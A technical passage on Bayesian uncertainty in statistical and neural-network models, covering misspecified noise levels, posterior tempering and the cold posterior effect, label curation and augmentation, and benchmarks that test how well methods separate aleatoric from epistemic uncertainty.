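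| Readings | Assumed σ | Prior weight | Stated epistemic variance | Actual mean squared error of the estimate | Stated predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.474 | 0.252 | 9.47 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.0089 | 0.0011 | 9.01 |

After ten readings, the wrong σ distorts both the centre and the width of the forecast. The prior mean has five times the weight it should have, and the estimate's squared error is almost three times what it would be with the correct σ. After 1,000 readings, the estimate is nearly as good as it could be, but the predictive variance is still nine times too large, so the forecast's 50% interval contains about 96% of new readings.

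More data correct the centre of the predictive distribution, because the average of many readings outweighs the prior at any assumed noise level. They don't correct its width, because the predictive variance includes σ² as a term and the model treats σ² as known. The scatter of 1,000 readings would show that σ is close to 1, but when σ is fixed, the posterior depends on the readings only through their average. With a prior on σ², the model could estimate the noise level from the scatter.

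With plenty of data, assuming σ = 3 when the true value is 1 adds 0.65 nats of log loss per forecast. Underestimating σ by the same factor, at 1/3, adds 2.9 nats, and the 95% interval then contains only 49% of new readings.

### Tempering the likelihood or the whole posterior

Tempering means raising the likelihood to a power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. For Gaussian noise,

(exp[−Σ (yᵢ − θ)² / (2σ²)])^(1/T) = exp[−Σ (yᵢ − θ)² / (2Tσ²)].

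The right side is the likelihood for a noise variance of Tσ², so tempering a Gaussian likelihood gives exactly the same posterior as assuming that variance. A temperature below 1 gives each reading more weight, as if it appeared 1/T times in the data. In the example, T = 1/9 changes the assumed variance of 9 to the correct value of 1.

Many researchers temper the whole posterior instead, which raises the prior to the same power. This changes the variance of a Gaussian prior from τ² to Tτ². The ratio of noise variance to prior variance stays at σ²/τ², so the posterior mean doesn't change, and the posterior variance shrinks to T times its original value. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, notes that with Gaussian priors the two procedures differ only in the prior variance.

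Neither procedure determines how much noise to add when predicting the next reading. The table shows the options after ten readings, with an assumed σ of 3 and T = 1/9.

| Procedure | Prior weight | Epistemic variance | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tempering | 0.47 | 0.474 | 9.47 |
| Temper the likelihood, add noise of 9 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 9.09 |
| Temper the whole posterior, add noise of 9 | 0.47 | 0.053 | 9.05 |
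| Temper the whole posterior, add noise of 1 | 0.47 | 0.053 | 1.05 |
| Temper the likelihood, add noise of 1 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 1.09 |

Only the last row, which tempers the likelihood in both the posterior and the prediction, reproduces the correct forecast. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) credit this "twice-tempered" forecast to Wu and Martin, who proposed it because tempering the posterior alone can't fix a forecast that has the wrong width.

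### Three assumed noise levels in a Gaussian process

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tested how the best temperature depends on the error in the assumed noise level. They drew a function from a Gaussian process and took 100 readings of it with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They fitted the readings with the same prior over functions but three different assumed noise levels, and measured the log loss on new points at a range of temperatures.

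| Assumed noise standard deviation | Temperature with the lowest log loss |
|---|---|
| 1 (too high) | below 1 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 1 |
| 0.01 (too low) | above 1 |

Adlam and colleagues tempered the noise in the forecast as well as the posterior, as in the fourth row of the previous table. The temperature T then doesn't change the predicted mean, but multiplies the predictive variance by T. For a Gaussian forecast, the log loss is lowest when T equals the average ratio of squared error to stated variance. In the rod example, this average is 0.13 after ten readings with an assumed σ of 3, and about 9 with an assumed σ of 1/3. Tempering corrects the width of the forecast, but it can't undo the oversmoothing of the predicted curve caused by assuming too much noise.

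The prior was correct in this experiment, but it may not be with real data. This kind of tempering rescales the prior variance along with the noise, so a best temperature below 1 could mean that either was too large.

### Choosing a temperature from the data

McLatchie and colleagues show that choosing the temperature that predicts best often fails when only the posterior is tempered. They simulated 1,000 datasets from a Gaussian with known variance and raised the likelihood to powers from 0.01 to 100. Once the sample was moderately large, forecast quality barely changed over a wide range of powers.

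They also prove a general version that holds for misspecified models. If the posterior concentrates on one parameter value at every temperature in a fixed range, the forecasts at all those temperatures approach the forecast from that value. In the rod example with 1,000 readings and an assumed σ of 3, raising T from 0.01 to 100 increases the predictive variance only from 9.00 to 9.47, and no temperature brings it below 9.

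In small samples the temperature (the power to which the likelihood is raised) can matter, but choosing it from the data may work badly. When McLatchie and colleagues selected it by cross-validation, they usually got zero, which discards the data, or infinity, which discards the uncertainty about the parameter.

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, found similar extremes in linear regression with up to 5,000 observations. In one setting, their model assumed a noise variance of 1 but left out an input that added another 1 to the variance. Cross-validation on the log loss then selected a power that fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. A likely reason is that the forecast was too narrow, and tempering can widen it only by keeping the posterior wide, which requires discarding almost all the information in each new observation. Ray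 and colleagues prove that once the power falls below about 1/√n, the posterior mean no longer has its usual large-sample behaviour. Tempering therefore improves the forecast's width but makes its centre less accurate, whereas a larger noise variance would have corrected the width directly.

These results don't carry over to Bayesian neural networks. McLatchie and colleagues say that such networks never meet the assumptions behind the results, because many different weight settings fit the data equally well. Temperature can therefore still matter with tens of thousands of training examples.

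### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-20, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained a text network to judge whether IMDB film reviews were positive. In both cases, the ordinary posterior (T = 1) gave worse predictions than a single network trained in the usual way. Cooling the whole posterior improved both accuracy and log loss. The image network did much better at temperatures below 0.1 and was still better than at T = 1 down to 0.0001. The text network did best between about 0.01 and 0.2.

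This is puzzling because no temperature should beat T = 1 on average if the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact. At T = 0.01, 50,000 photographs count as much as five million would at T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues ruled out several errors in the computation, at least on the small networks where they could compare their sampling method with a more exact one. They also noticed that a typical network drawn from their prior put nearly every photograph into the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect, and they did not determine the cause.

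The effect also appears outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures were associated with better performance in Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to play simple arcade games from rewards.

The Gaussian examples suggest that an overestimated noise level is the cause, but classifiers have no separate σ² to check. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 for a photograph predicts that 30% of labels for that photograph would be something else. A prior over the probabilities is therefore also a prior over the noise, as with the coin. In one two-class calculation by Adlam and colleagues, the prior implied a 2% chance that two labels of the same input would differ, and cooling to T = 0.01 reduced this to about 0.4%.

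Tempering a classifier's likelihood also isn't the same as changing its noise level. If two classes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, squaring them gives 0.49 and 0.09, which add up to 0.58 rather than 1. This sum depends on the network's weights, so it doesn't cancel as the corresponding constant does for a Gaussian. Wenzel and colleagues therefore objected that a tempered classifier has no valid likelihood.

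### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison interpreted the missing probability as the chance that labellers disagree. Suppose S people label each photograph independently, and the photograph enters the dataset only if they all agree. If the network gives one person's label a probability p, the probability that all S people give that label is pˢ, which is the ordinary likelihood tempered with T = 1/S. With two labellers and label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the missing 0.42 is the probability that they disagree and the photograph is left out.

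CIFAR-10 went through a process like this. Its labellers were told to leave out doubtful images, and its creator then checked every label. The match with tempering is only approximate, because the full model also needs the rejected photographs, which nobody kept. In simulations, the best temperature was roughly 1/S when the rejected inputs were missing, and 1 when Aitchison used the full model.

Aitchison tested the idea on real images in three ways. The first used Galaxy Zoo 2, where about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. One dataset contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and another contained the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. Cooling changed the test error and log loss by a factor of about three on the high-agreement dataset, but by only about 20% on the random one.

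The second test used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Cooling helped a lot when the network trained on one label per photograph, and far less when it trained on all of them. Aitchison concedes that 50 labels strengthen the likelihood much as tempering does, but argues that a Bayesian should use all available labels.

In the third test, Aitchison replaced some labels with random ones. As label noise rose, the benefit of cooling shrank and eventually reversed. Aitchison took this as evidence against a bad prior as the explanation for that benefit, since noisy labels shouldn't correct a bad prior. That doesn't follow if the prior is bad because it puts too much probability on noisy labels, since adding noise would then make it more accurate.

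### How confident one label should make a classifier

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, argued that the standard model expects too much label noise even without any special process of selection. Take a problem with 100 classes, and suppose that before seeing a photograph's label, every set of class probabilities is equally likely. This is the many-class version of the Beta(1, 1) prior for a coin, and it acts like one imaginary observation of each class. One real label raises the count for its class to 2 out of a total of 101. The model therefore gives the label it has just seen a probability of

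2/101, or about 2%.

Tempering the likelihood makes the label count 1/T times. At T = 0.01 the probability is (1 + 100)/(100 + 100), or 50.5%. Leaving the likelihood alone and reducing each imaginary observation from 1 to 0.01 gives the same probability, (0.01 + 1)/(1 + 1). Kapoor and colleagues call this second option the noisy Dirichlet model. Its prior favours class probabilities close to 0 or 1 at the training photographs, but not at other inputs, and it doesn't favour any particular class.

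The 2% figure isn't a prediction about real networks, because a network's prior isn't uniform over class probabilities and the network also learns about each photograph from similar ones. But Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The standard model was most accurate at T = 0.001, while the noisy Dirichlet model did about equally well at every temperature, including 1. The best temperature and the best size for the imaginary observations both changed with the amount of label noise they added.

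Kapoor and colleagues used a Gaussian approximation in the experiment because the exact version was numerically unstable, so the experiment doesn't quite test the model in the calculation. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) showed in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* that the approximation changes the likelihood as well as the prior. Neither change alone matched the accuracy of a cold posterior.

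### Flipped and cropped photographs

Image networks usually train on randomly altered copies of each photograph, a practice called data augmentation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) identified augmentation as the main cause of the cold posterior effect. The paper used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and found that Bayesian networks did well at T = 1 and that the effect vanished without augmentation. This is evidence that careful labelling alone doesn't explain the effect, since the CIFAR-10 labels were just as clean without augmentation.

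Kapoor and colleagues explained why augmentation would have this effect. If each photograph has K possible versions and every training step picks one at random, the log-likelihood that training uses is, on average,

(1/K) Σ ln p(label | version j),

summed over the K versions. Each version's likelihood is therefore raised to the power 1/K, as if someone had tempered it with T = K. Cooling to T = 1/K cancels this. The correction is right only if the K versions are as informative as K separate photographs. If they were all identical, the average would already be the correct likelihood, and cooling would count one label K times.

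In their experiments, more varied augmentation did need lower temperatures. Horizontal or vertical flips, which give two versions of each image, worked best at T = 1. Random crops, with or without flips, give about 100 versions and worked best between 0.01 and 0.1. AugMix, a much more varied method, needed 0.0001 or less.

Augmentation can't be the whole explanation. The text network in Wenzel and colleagues' original experiments didn't use it, yet it predicted best at a temperature below 1. The later study with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo got good results from the same kind of network at T = 1, which suggests that the sampling method or another detail of the set-up caused the effect. Marek and colleagues cite work by Nabarro and others, who built augmentation into a valid likelihood by averaging the network's predictions over the altered copies, and still found that cooling helped. Kapoor and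 colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still be a poor description of how people label photographs.

### A prior that expects clean labels

If the standard prior implies too much noise, a better prior should make cooling unnecessary. Marek and colleagues first tried a Gaussian prior with larger weights. Networks drawn from such a prior make very confident predictions, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 at T = 1 had low confidence whatever the scale of the prior. A cold posterior could reach 99% confidence even when the prior's own predictions were close to uniform over the ten classes.

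They then put a prior directly on the predictions for the training photographs. Like the noisy Dirichlet model, this prior favours class probabilities near zero. The exact version gives infinite density to a probability of zero, which makes the posterior over the weights invalid. Their version, DirClip, stops the density from rising once a probability falls below a chosen floor. With DirClip and no tempering, training accuracy rose from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly matching a cold posterior.

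DirClip is hard to use. At its stronger settings, sampling from a random start gave only 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. Sampling worked only when the network started from weights that already fitted every training label. The prior also favors small class probabilities more than confident predictions. At one setting with three classes, it gives about 300 times more density to an almost even split between two classes than to 99% for one class.

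Still, the DirClip result shows that changing only the prior can replace most of the cooling on CIFAR-10. It supports the clean-label explanation as much as the bad-prior one, because DirClip adds a belief about label noise to the prior.

### Cooling to correct an approximation

The explanations so far all attribute the benefit of cooling to errors in the model. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that cooling can help even when the prior and the noise level are exactly right. Mean-field variational inference is a popular approximation that treats the weights as independent under the posterior. Statisticians usually expect it to understate uncertainty, and for the weights themselves it does.

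Suppose a linear regression has two inputs that are always equal in the data. The data then constrain the sum of the two coefficients but not their difference. In the exact posterior the coefficients are strongly negatively correlated, since one can be higher if the other is lower. An approximation with independent coefficients can't represent this correlation, so it makes the sum too uncertain and the difference too certain.

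The size of the error depends on the number of inputs. Suppose all P inputs are equal in the data and each coefficient has a prior variance of 1. For a test input of length 1 in the observed direction, suppose the data reduce the exact variance of the prediction from 1 to 0.005. Cooling the approximation multiplies its variance by T and leaves its mean unchanged, so the temperature that restores the exact answer is the exact variance divided by the approximate variance.

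| Inputs | Approximate variance, same direction as the data | Temperature that corrects it | Approximate variance, a direction the data never covered (exact value 1) | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 101 |
| 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.006 | 0.84 | 1.2 |

With 1,024 inputs, the approximation has learned almost nothing from informative data, and only a very cold posterior gives the right width. The same cooling would make forecasts in the other directions far too narrow. Odgers and colleagues prove that in Bayesian linear regression with equal prior variances, the approximate predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact average. On real regression datasets with 500 fixed basis functions, the best temperature was below 1 for test points similar to the training data and higher, often above 1, for dissimilar points.

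The paper's proofs cover linear models with a known noise level. For neural networks, it includes only one preliminary comparison, in which a network with 512-unit layers gave wider intervals around a simple wave than one with 16-unit layers. It includes no test of whether the same mechanism causes the cold posterior effect in image classifiers.

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared seven approximate inference methods on three image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10), using four families of prior (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t). They varied the temperature from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and ran each combination with three random seeds and no data augmentation.

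The family of prior made almost no difference to accuracy or to the effect of temperature. The inference method made a large one:

- Two mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, improved markedly when cooled, but were the least accurate methods even at their best temperatures.
- Results for the Laplace approximation were mixed and depended on the measure of performance.
- Four methods that train a group of networks and push them apart depended much less on temperature. They often matched or beat ordinary training.

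Every method used the same photographs and labels, so clean labels alone can't explain why some methods needed cooling and others hardly did. But the fact that cooling had little effect on the group methods doesn't show that the exact posterior would do well at T = 1. A small group of networks can represent only a little of a wide posterior, and Marek and colleagues point out that a very cold posterior approaches a group of separately trained networks.

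The finding about priors is also narrow. The four families differ mainly in how often they allow very large weights, and Cheng and colleagues kept each family's settings fixed. They didn't test priors on a network's predictions, such as DirClip, or priors learned from data. They also didn't test misspecified likelihoods or tempering of the likelihood alone. Neither 2026 study varied the label noise, so the studies don't show how much of the benefit of cooling would remain with accurate inference and the right assumed noise level.

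## How well trained models separate the two parts

Researchers usually estimate the two parts for a neural network by comparing several versions of it. A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with different units switched off at random. For a numerical outcome, each version predicts a mean and a noise variance. The average of the predicted variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted means estimates the epistemic part, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains for ensembles. When the outcome is a class, researchers use the entropy split instead.

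Training usually rewards accurate forecasts, but a forecast's accuracy doesn't determine how much of its uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. Checking the two estimates directly requires the true value of each, which ordinary datasets don't contain.

### A benchmark with known answers

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the inputs of 13 real datasets and simulating the outcomes. For each task, they drew a function from a known prior and added Gaussian noise of known variance. They then conditioned the same prior on the resulting training data. This gives what they call the reference posterior, the correct posterior over functions for someone who knows the prior and the noise level.

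The three kinds of prior were Gaussian processes, sums of regression trees, and small Bayesian neural networks. The Gaussian-process posterior has an exact formula, but the other two need simulation. In a check, the 90% intervals from all three contained the true function about 90% of the time. Combining the three priors with four noise patterns, two ways of placing the training inputs and 13 datasets gives 312 tasks, each run with ten random seeds.

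The true aleatoric uncertainty at an input is the noise variance there. For the true epistemic uncertainty, Wizgall and colleagues mainly use

posterior variance + (model's prediction − posterior mean)²,

which they call posterior excess risk. The second term counts the model's own mistakes. In the earlier example of a manual that gave σ = 3 instead of 1, the correct posterior variance after ten readings was 0.091, but the estimate's mean squared error was 0.252. The difference, 0.161, is the average size of that second term.

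Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods by how well they ranked inputs from least to most uncertain. Rank correlations with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The methods were generally better at ranking aleatoric uncertainty, even though they had only one noisy outcome per training point.

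VLGP and SNGP-Het did best on both parts. VLGP uses one Gaussian process for the function and another for the logarithm of the noise variance. SNGP-Het puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the posterior variance more closely than it followed the posterior excess risk. This is to be expected of methods that measure spread, since misfit shared by all versions of a model doesn't increase the spread between them.

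These scores don't measure the size of the variances, so a method that made every epistemic variance 100 times too small could still score 1. The deep ensembles had only ten members, and Wizgall and colleagues estimate that the random error in a variance computed from ten values limits the rank correlation to about 0.7. With the 128 samples they used for dropout, the limit is about 0.97. Some of the gap between ensembles and the best methods may therefore be due to the small number of members, since each extra member requires training another network.

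The separation also depends on the network's internal features. An ordinary network can map very different inputs to nearly the same features, so a Gaussian process on top can't detect unfamiliar inputs. SNGP-Het guards against this with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. For four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, adding this constraint raised the correlation between their estimates and posterior excess risk by 0.10 to 0.11, but it made no difference to ensembles or dropout.

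Researchers have often tested epistemic estimates indirectly, by using them to detect unfamiliar data. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and used them to pick out red ones. The ranking of methods closely matched the ranking from direct testing, but red wines are chemically so different from white ones that distance from the training data is enough to identify them. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the two rankings no longer agreed. Ensembles then did best, and VLGP and SNGP-Het performed close to chance.

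### Correlated estimates and correlated truths

In 2024, Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues reported that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of image classifiers were so strongly correlated that they seemed to measure the same thing. The correlation was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that this doesn't show a failure, because good estimates must be correlated if the true quantities are.

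In the benchmark, true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have an average rank correlation of 0.42 when posterior variance is the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Some correlation is expected, because noisier data leave more epistemic uncertainty.

Wizgall and colleagues define excess entanglement as the correlation between a method's two estimates minus the correlation between the two true values. The table lists excess entanglement for both definitions of epistemic uncertainty.

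| Method | Correlation between the two estimates | Excess, using posterior variance | Excess, using posterior excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost-NIG (evidential trees) | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

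The values in the last column are higher because posterior excess risk includes each model's own errors, which are less correlated with the noise. Under that definition, the true correlation is only 0.14 to 0.31, depending on the method.

Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, conclude that entanglement is less severe than the 2024 work suggested, at least relative to posterior variance. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark covers only regression and the earlier figures came from classifiers. In classification, the two parts are also linked because neither can exceed the total entropy. If a two-class forecast gives one class a probability of 0.999, the total entropy is 0.008 nats, so both parts must be tiny. A test set with many easy images will therefore produce correlated estimates whatever the method. This may be why, in *Position* (2026), the relation between the two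 estimates hardly changed when up to half of the "cat" and "dog" labels in CIFAR-10 were swapped.

An excess of zero doesn't prove that the separation is clean either. Suppose a method's epistemic estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the true values and its aleatoric estimates have a correlation of 0.8. If the errors in the two sets of estimates were unrelated, the estimates would correlate with each other at only about 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.42, or 0.20. For the excess to be zero, they would have to correlate at 0.42, as the true values do, so their errors would have to be related.

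The evidential methods output normal–inverse-gamma parameters, and their known flaw is that the forecast does not determine how the variance splits into the two parts. The epistemic estimate is the aleatoric estimate divided by κ, but any positive κ can give the same forecast if another parameter changes to compensate. The aleatoric share of the variance is 50% at κ = 1 and 90% at κ = 9. The usual training penalty pushes κ down wherever errors are large, so noisy regions get higher epistemic estimates. In NGBoost-NIG, κ varied so little that the two estimates ranked the inputs identically.

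### Randomizing the labels

Another kind of test adds noise on purpose to see whether the epistemic estimate changes. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels in Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 with random ones. They retrained the networks at each noise level and measured both kinds of uncertainty on unaltered test images. They report the percentage change in mutual information, the epistemic estimate, for each 1% rise in the aleatoric estimate, ignoring the sign of the change. They regard 0 as perfect separation, 1 as full entanglement and anything above 0.3 as a substantial problem.

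The experiments used three approximations to the posterior. The "low-rank" version lets each weight matrix vary in only a few independent directions, the "full-rank" version removes that limit, and the third is dropout. Some networks learned all their weights from the noisy data. Others used a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet and learned only a final layer.

| Labels replaced | Low-rank, all layers, Fashion-MNIST | Low-rank, all layers, CIFAR-10 | Low-rank, final layer only, CIFAR-10 | Full-rank, final layer only, CIFAR-10 | Dropout, final layer only, CIFAR-10 |
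|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.34 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 40% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The low-rank networks' epistemic estimate barely changed when all layers were trained, but when only the final layer was trained, mutual information rose about tenfold, from 0.0045 to 0.047 nats at 50% noise. The ratio is still below 1 because the aleatoric estimate rose more, by roughly 1,300%.

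Toure and Stephens blame the frozen layers and write that none of the three posterior approximations could compensate for them. But their results are better for the full-rank version, which stayed below 0.3 at every noise level except the lowest. Its mutual information rose from 0.039 to 0.072 nats. This increase of 0.033 nats is not much less than the low-rank model's 0.042, but it is a far smaller percentage because the starting value was higher. The comparison between training methods is also confounded by network size, since the networks with every layer trained on CIFAR-10 were small and the frozen network was a much larger ResNet.

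De Jong and colleagues ran a similar test, randomizing anywhere from none to all of the labels. The epistemic estimate based on mutual information stayed fairly steady, then fell when every label was random. An alternative called Gaussian logits did much worse, probably because its epistemic score is the entropy of the class probabilities after averaging over the networks' disagreement. If every network gave "cat" a 75% chance and "dog" 25%, the score would be 0.56 nats even though the networks agreed.

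Aleatoric estimates generally rose as the share of the training set used increased from 1% to 100%, although the noise in the labels stayed the same. This is probably because networks trained on few images fit them too closely and become overconfident.

### How much exact inference would rise

De Jong and colleagues assume that true epistemic uncertainty stays roughly constant as label noise increases. In the Gaussian model with plenty of data, mutual information does stay roughly constant, but the posterior variance grows in proportion to the noise variance.

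The same contrast appears with labels. Suppose 100 photographs look alike to a classifier and all have the label "cat". With a uniform prior on the probability of "cat" rather than "dog", the posterior is Beta(101, 1). Replacing half of the labels with random ones typically leaves 75 "cat" labels and 25 "dog" labels, which gives a posterior of Beta(76, 26).

| | All labels "cat" | Half replaced at random | Percentage rise in the epistemic part per 1% rise in the aleatoric part |
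|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric part (nats) | 0.051 | 0.563 | |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0041 | 0.0049 | 0.017 |
| Aleatoric part of the variance | 0.0096 | 0.188 | |
| Epistemic part of the variance | 0.00009 | 0.0018 | 1 |

Exact inference gives a ratio of 0.017 for mutual information, close to the 0.009 and 0.020 for the networks in which all layers were trained. For variance, the ratio is exactly 1, because the epistemic part of a Beta distribution's variance equals the aleatoric part divided by the sum of the distribution's two parameters. By the standard of the label-noise test, exact inference would be fully entangled.

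Mutual information can also rise steeply with label noise under exact inference when the learner has to choose between sharply different rules. Suppose two equally likely rules disagree about every label, and the learner has seen five labels. If 5% of labels are wrong, the expected mutual information between the rule and the next label is 0.0027 nats. If 25% are wrong, it is 0.043 nats, 16 times as much, because five labels that noisy often don't settle which rule is right. The aleatoric part rises from 0.199 to 0.562 nats, a factor of only about 2.8.

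The tenfold rise in the frozen low-rank model therefore isn't proof of an error. It looks suspicious because CIFAR-10 has thousands of examples per class, which should resemble the photographs more than the five labels. But nobody has computed the exact posterior for these networks, so the label-noise test can measure how sensitive an estimate is but not whether that sensitivity is correct.

Some researchers treat the sensitivity as useful. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) uses two epistemic estimates, one that allows noise to vary between examples and one that doesn't. Comparing them on a test image helps show whether cleaner labels or more data would reduce the epistemic uncertainty for that image more.

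### Ensembles that agree for the wrong reason

Robin Young proves two results about ensembles in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, the source of the earlier hidden-bit example. One concerns networks that, like prior-fitted networks, train on many datasets drawn from a prior. Young assumes that the networks can represent the exact posterior predictive distribution, that this distribution uniquely minimizes expected log loss, and that training eventually reaches it from any random start. All members of the ensemble then end up with the same forecast, so their disagreement falls to zero, but the true epistemic uncertainty doesn't change because it depends only on the problem.

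In the hidden-bit example, the best forecast at the unobserved input is 50–50, and every successfully trained network learns to give it. An ensemble sampled from the posterior would instead contain some networks confident of one answer and some confident of the other. Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks, in the version where outcomes match the hidden bit 90% of the time. The true mutual information is 0.368 nats, but the ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training.

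This theorem doesn't cover ordinary deep ensembles, which train on a single dataset, but something similar can happen with them. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that the epistemic part fell to nearly zero across its datasets. The ensembles' modest gains in log loss came almost entirely from more accurate average predictions.

Young's other result covers linear models with more weights than data points, trained by gradient descent to fit noiseless data exactly. The simplest case has two weights and one data point, at the input (1, 0). The second weight doesn't affect the prediction at that input, so training leaves it at its random starting value. If the starting values have variance α², the ensemble members' predictions at the input (0, 1) also have variance α². The exact posterior variance there equals the prior variance, τ². The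 ensemble's estimate is therefore (α/τ)² times the exact variance, where α is a setting of the training procedure. In a test with 60 weights, 20 data points and 256 members, the measured disagreement matched Young's formula with a median error of 1.9%.

Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty is too strong for the linear case. There, the ensemble's variance is α² times a factor that depends on how far the input lies outside the directions covered by the data, and the exact posterior variance is τ² times the same factor. The two variances would therefore have a rank correlation of 1 across inputs, even if α were a hundredth of τ and the ensemble's variances were 10,000 times too small.

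This agreement doesn't hold when the readings are noisy. If the one reading at (1, 0) has noise variance τ², the exact posterior variance at that input is τ²/2. But every member still fits the reading exactly, so they all predict the same value there and the ensemble shows no epistemic uncertainty. Adding a ridge penalty doesn't help, because it gives the loss a single minimum, and fully trained members would then make the same predictions at every input.

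In 2018, Ian Osband and colleagues proposed starting each ensemble member from a random draw from the prior and keeping it anchored to that draw during training, so that the ensemble can sample from the posterior. For noisy data in a linear model, each member also needs its own random noise added to the outcomes, with the same variance σ² as the real noise. The accuracy of the ensemble's spread therefore depends on the accuracy of the assumed noise level.
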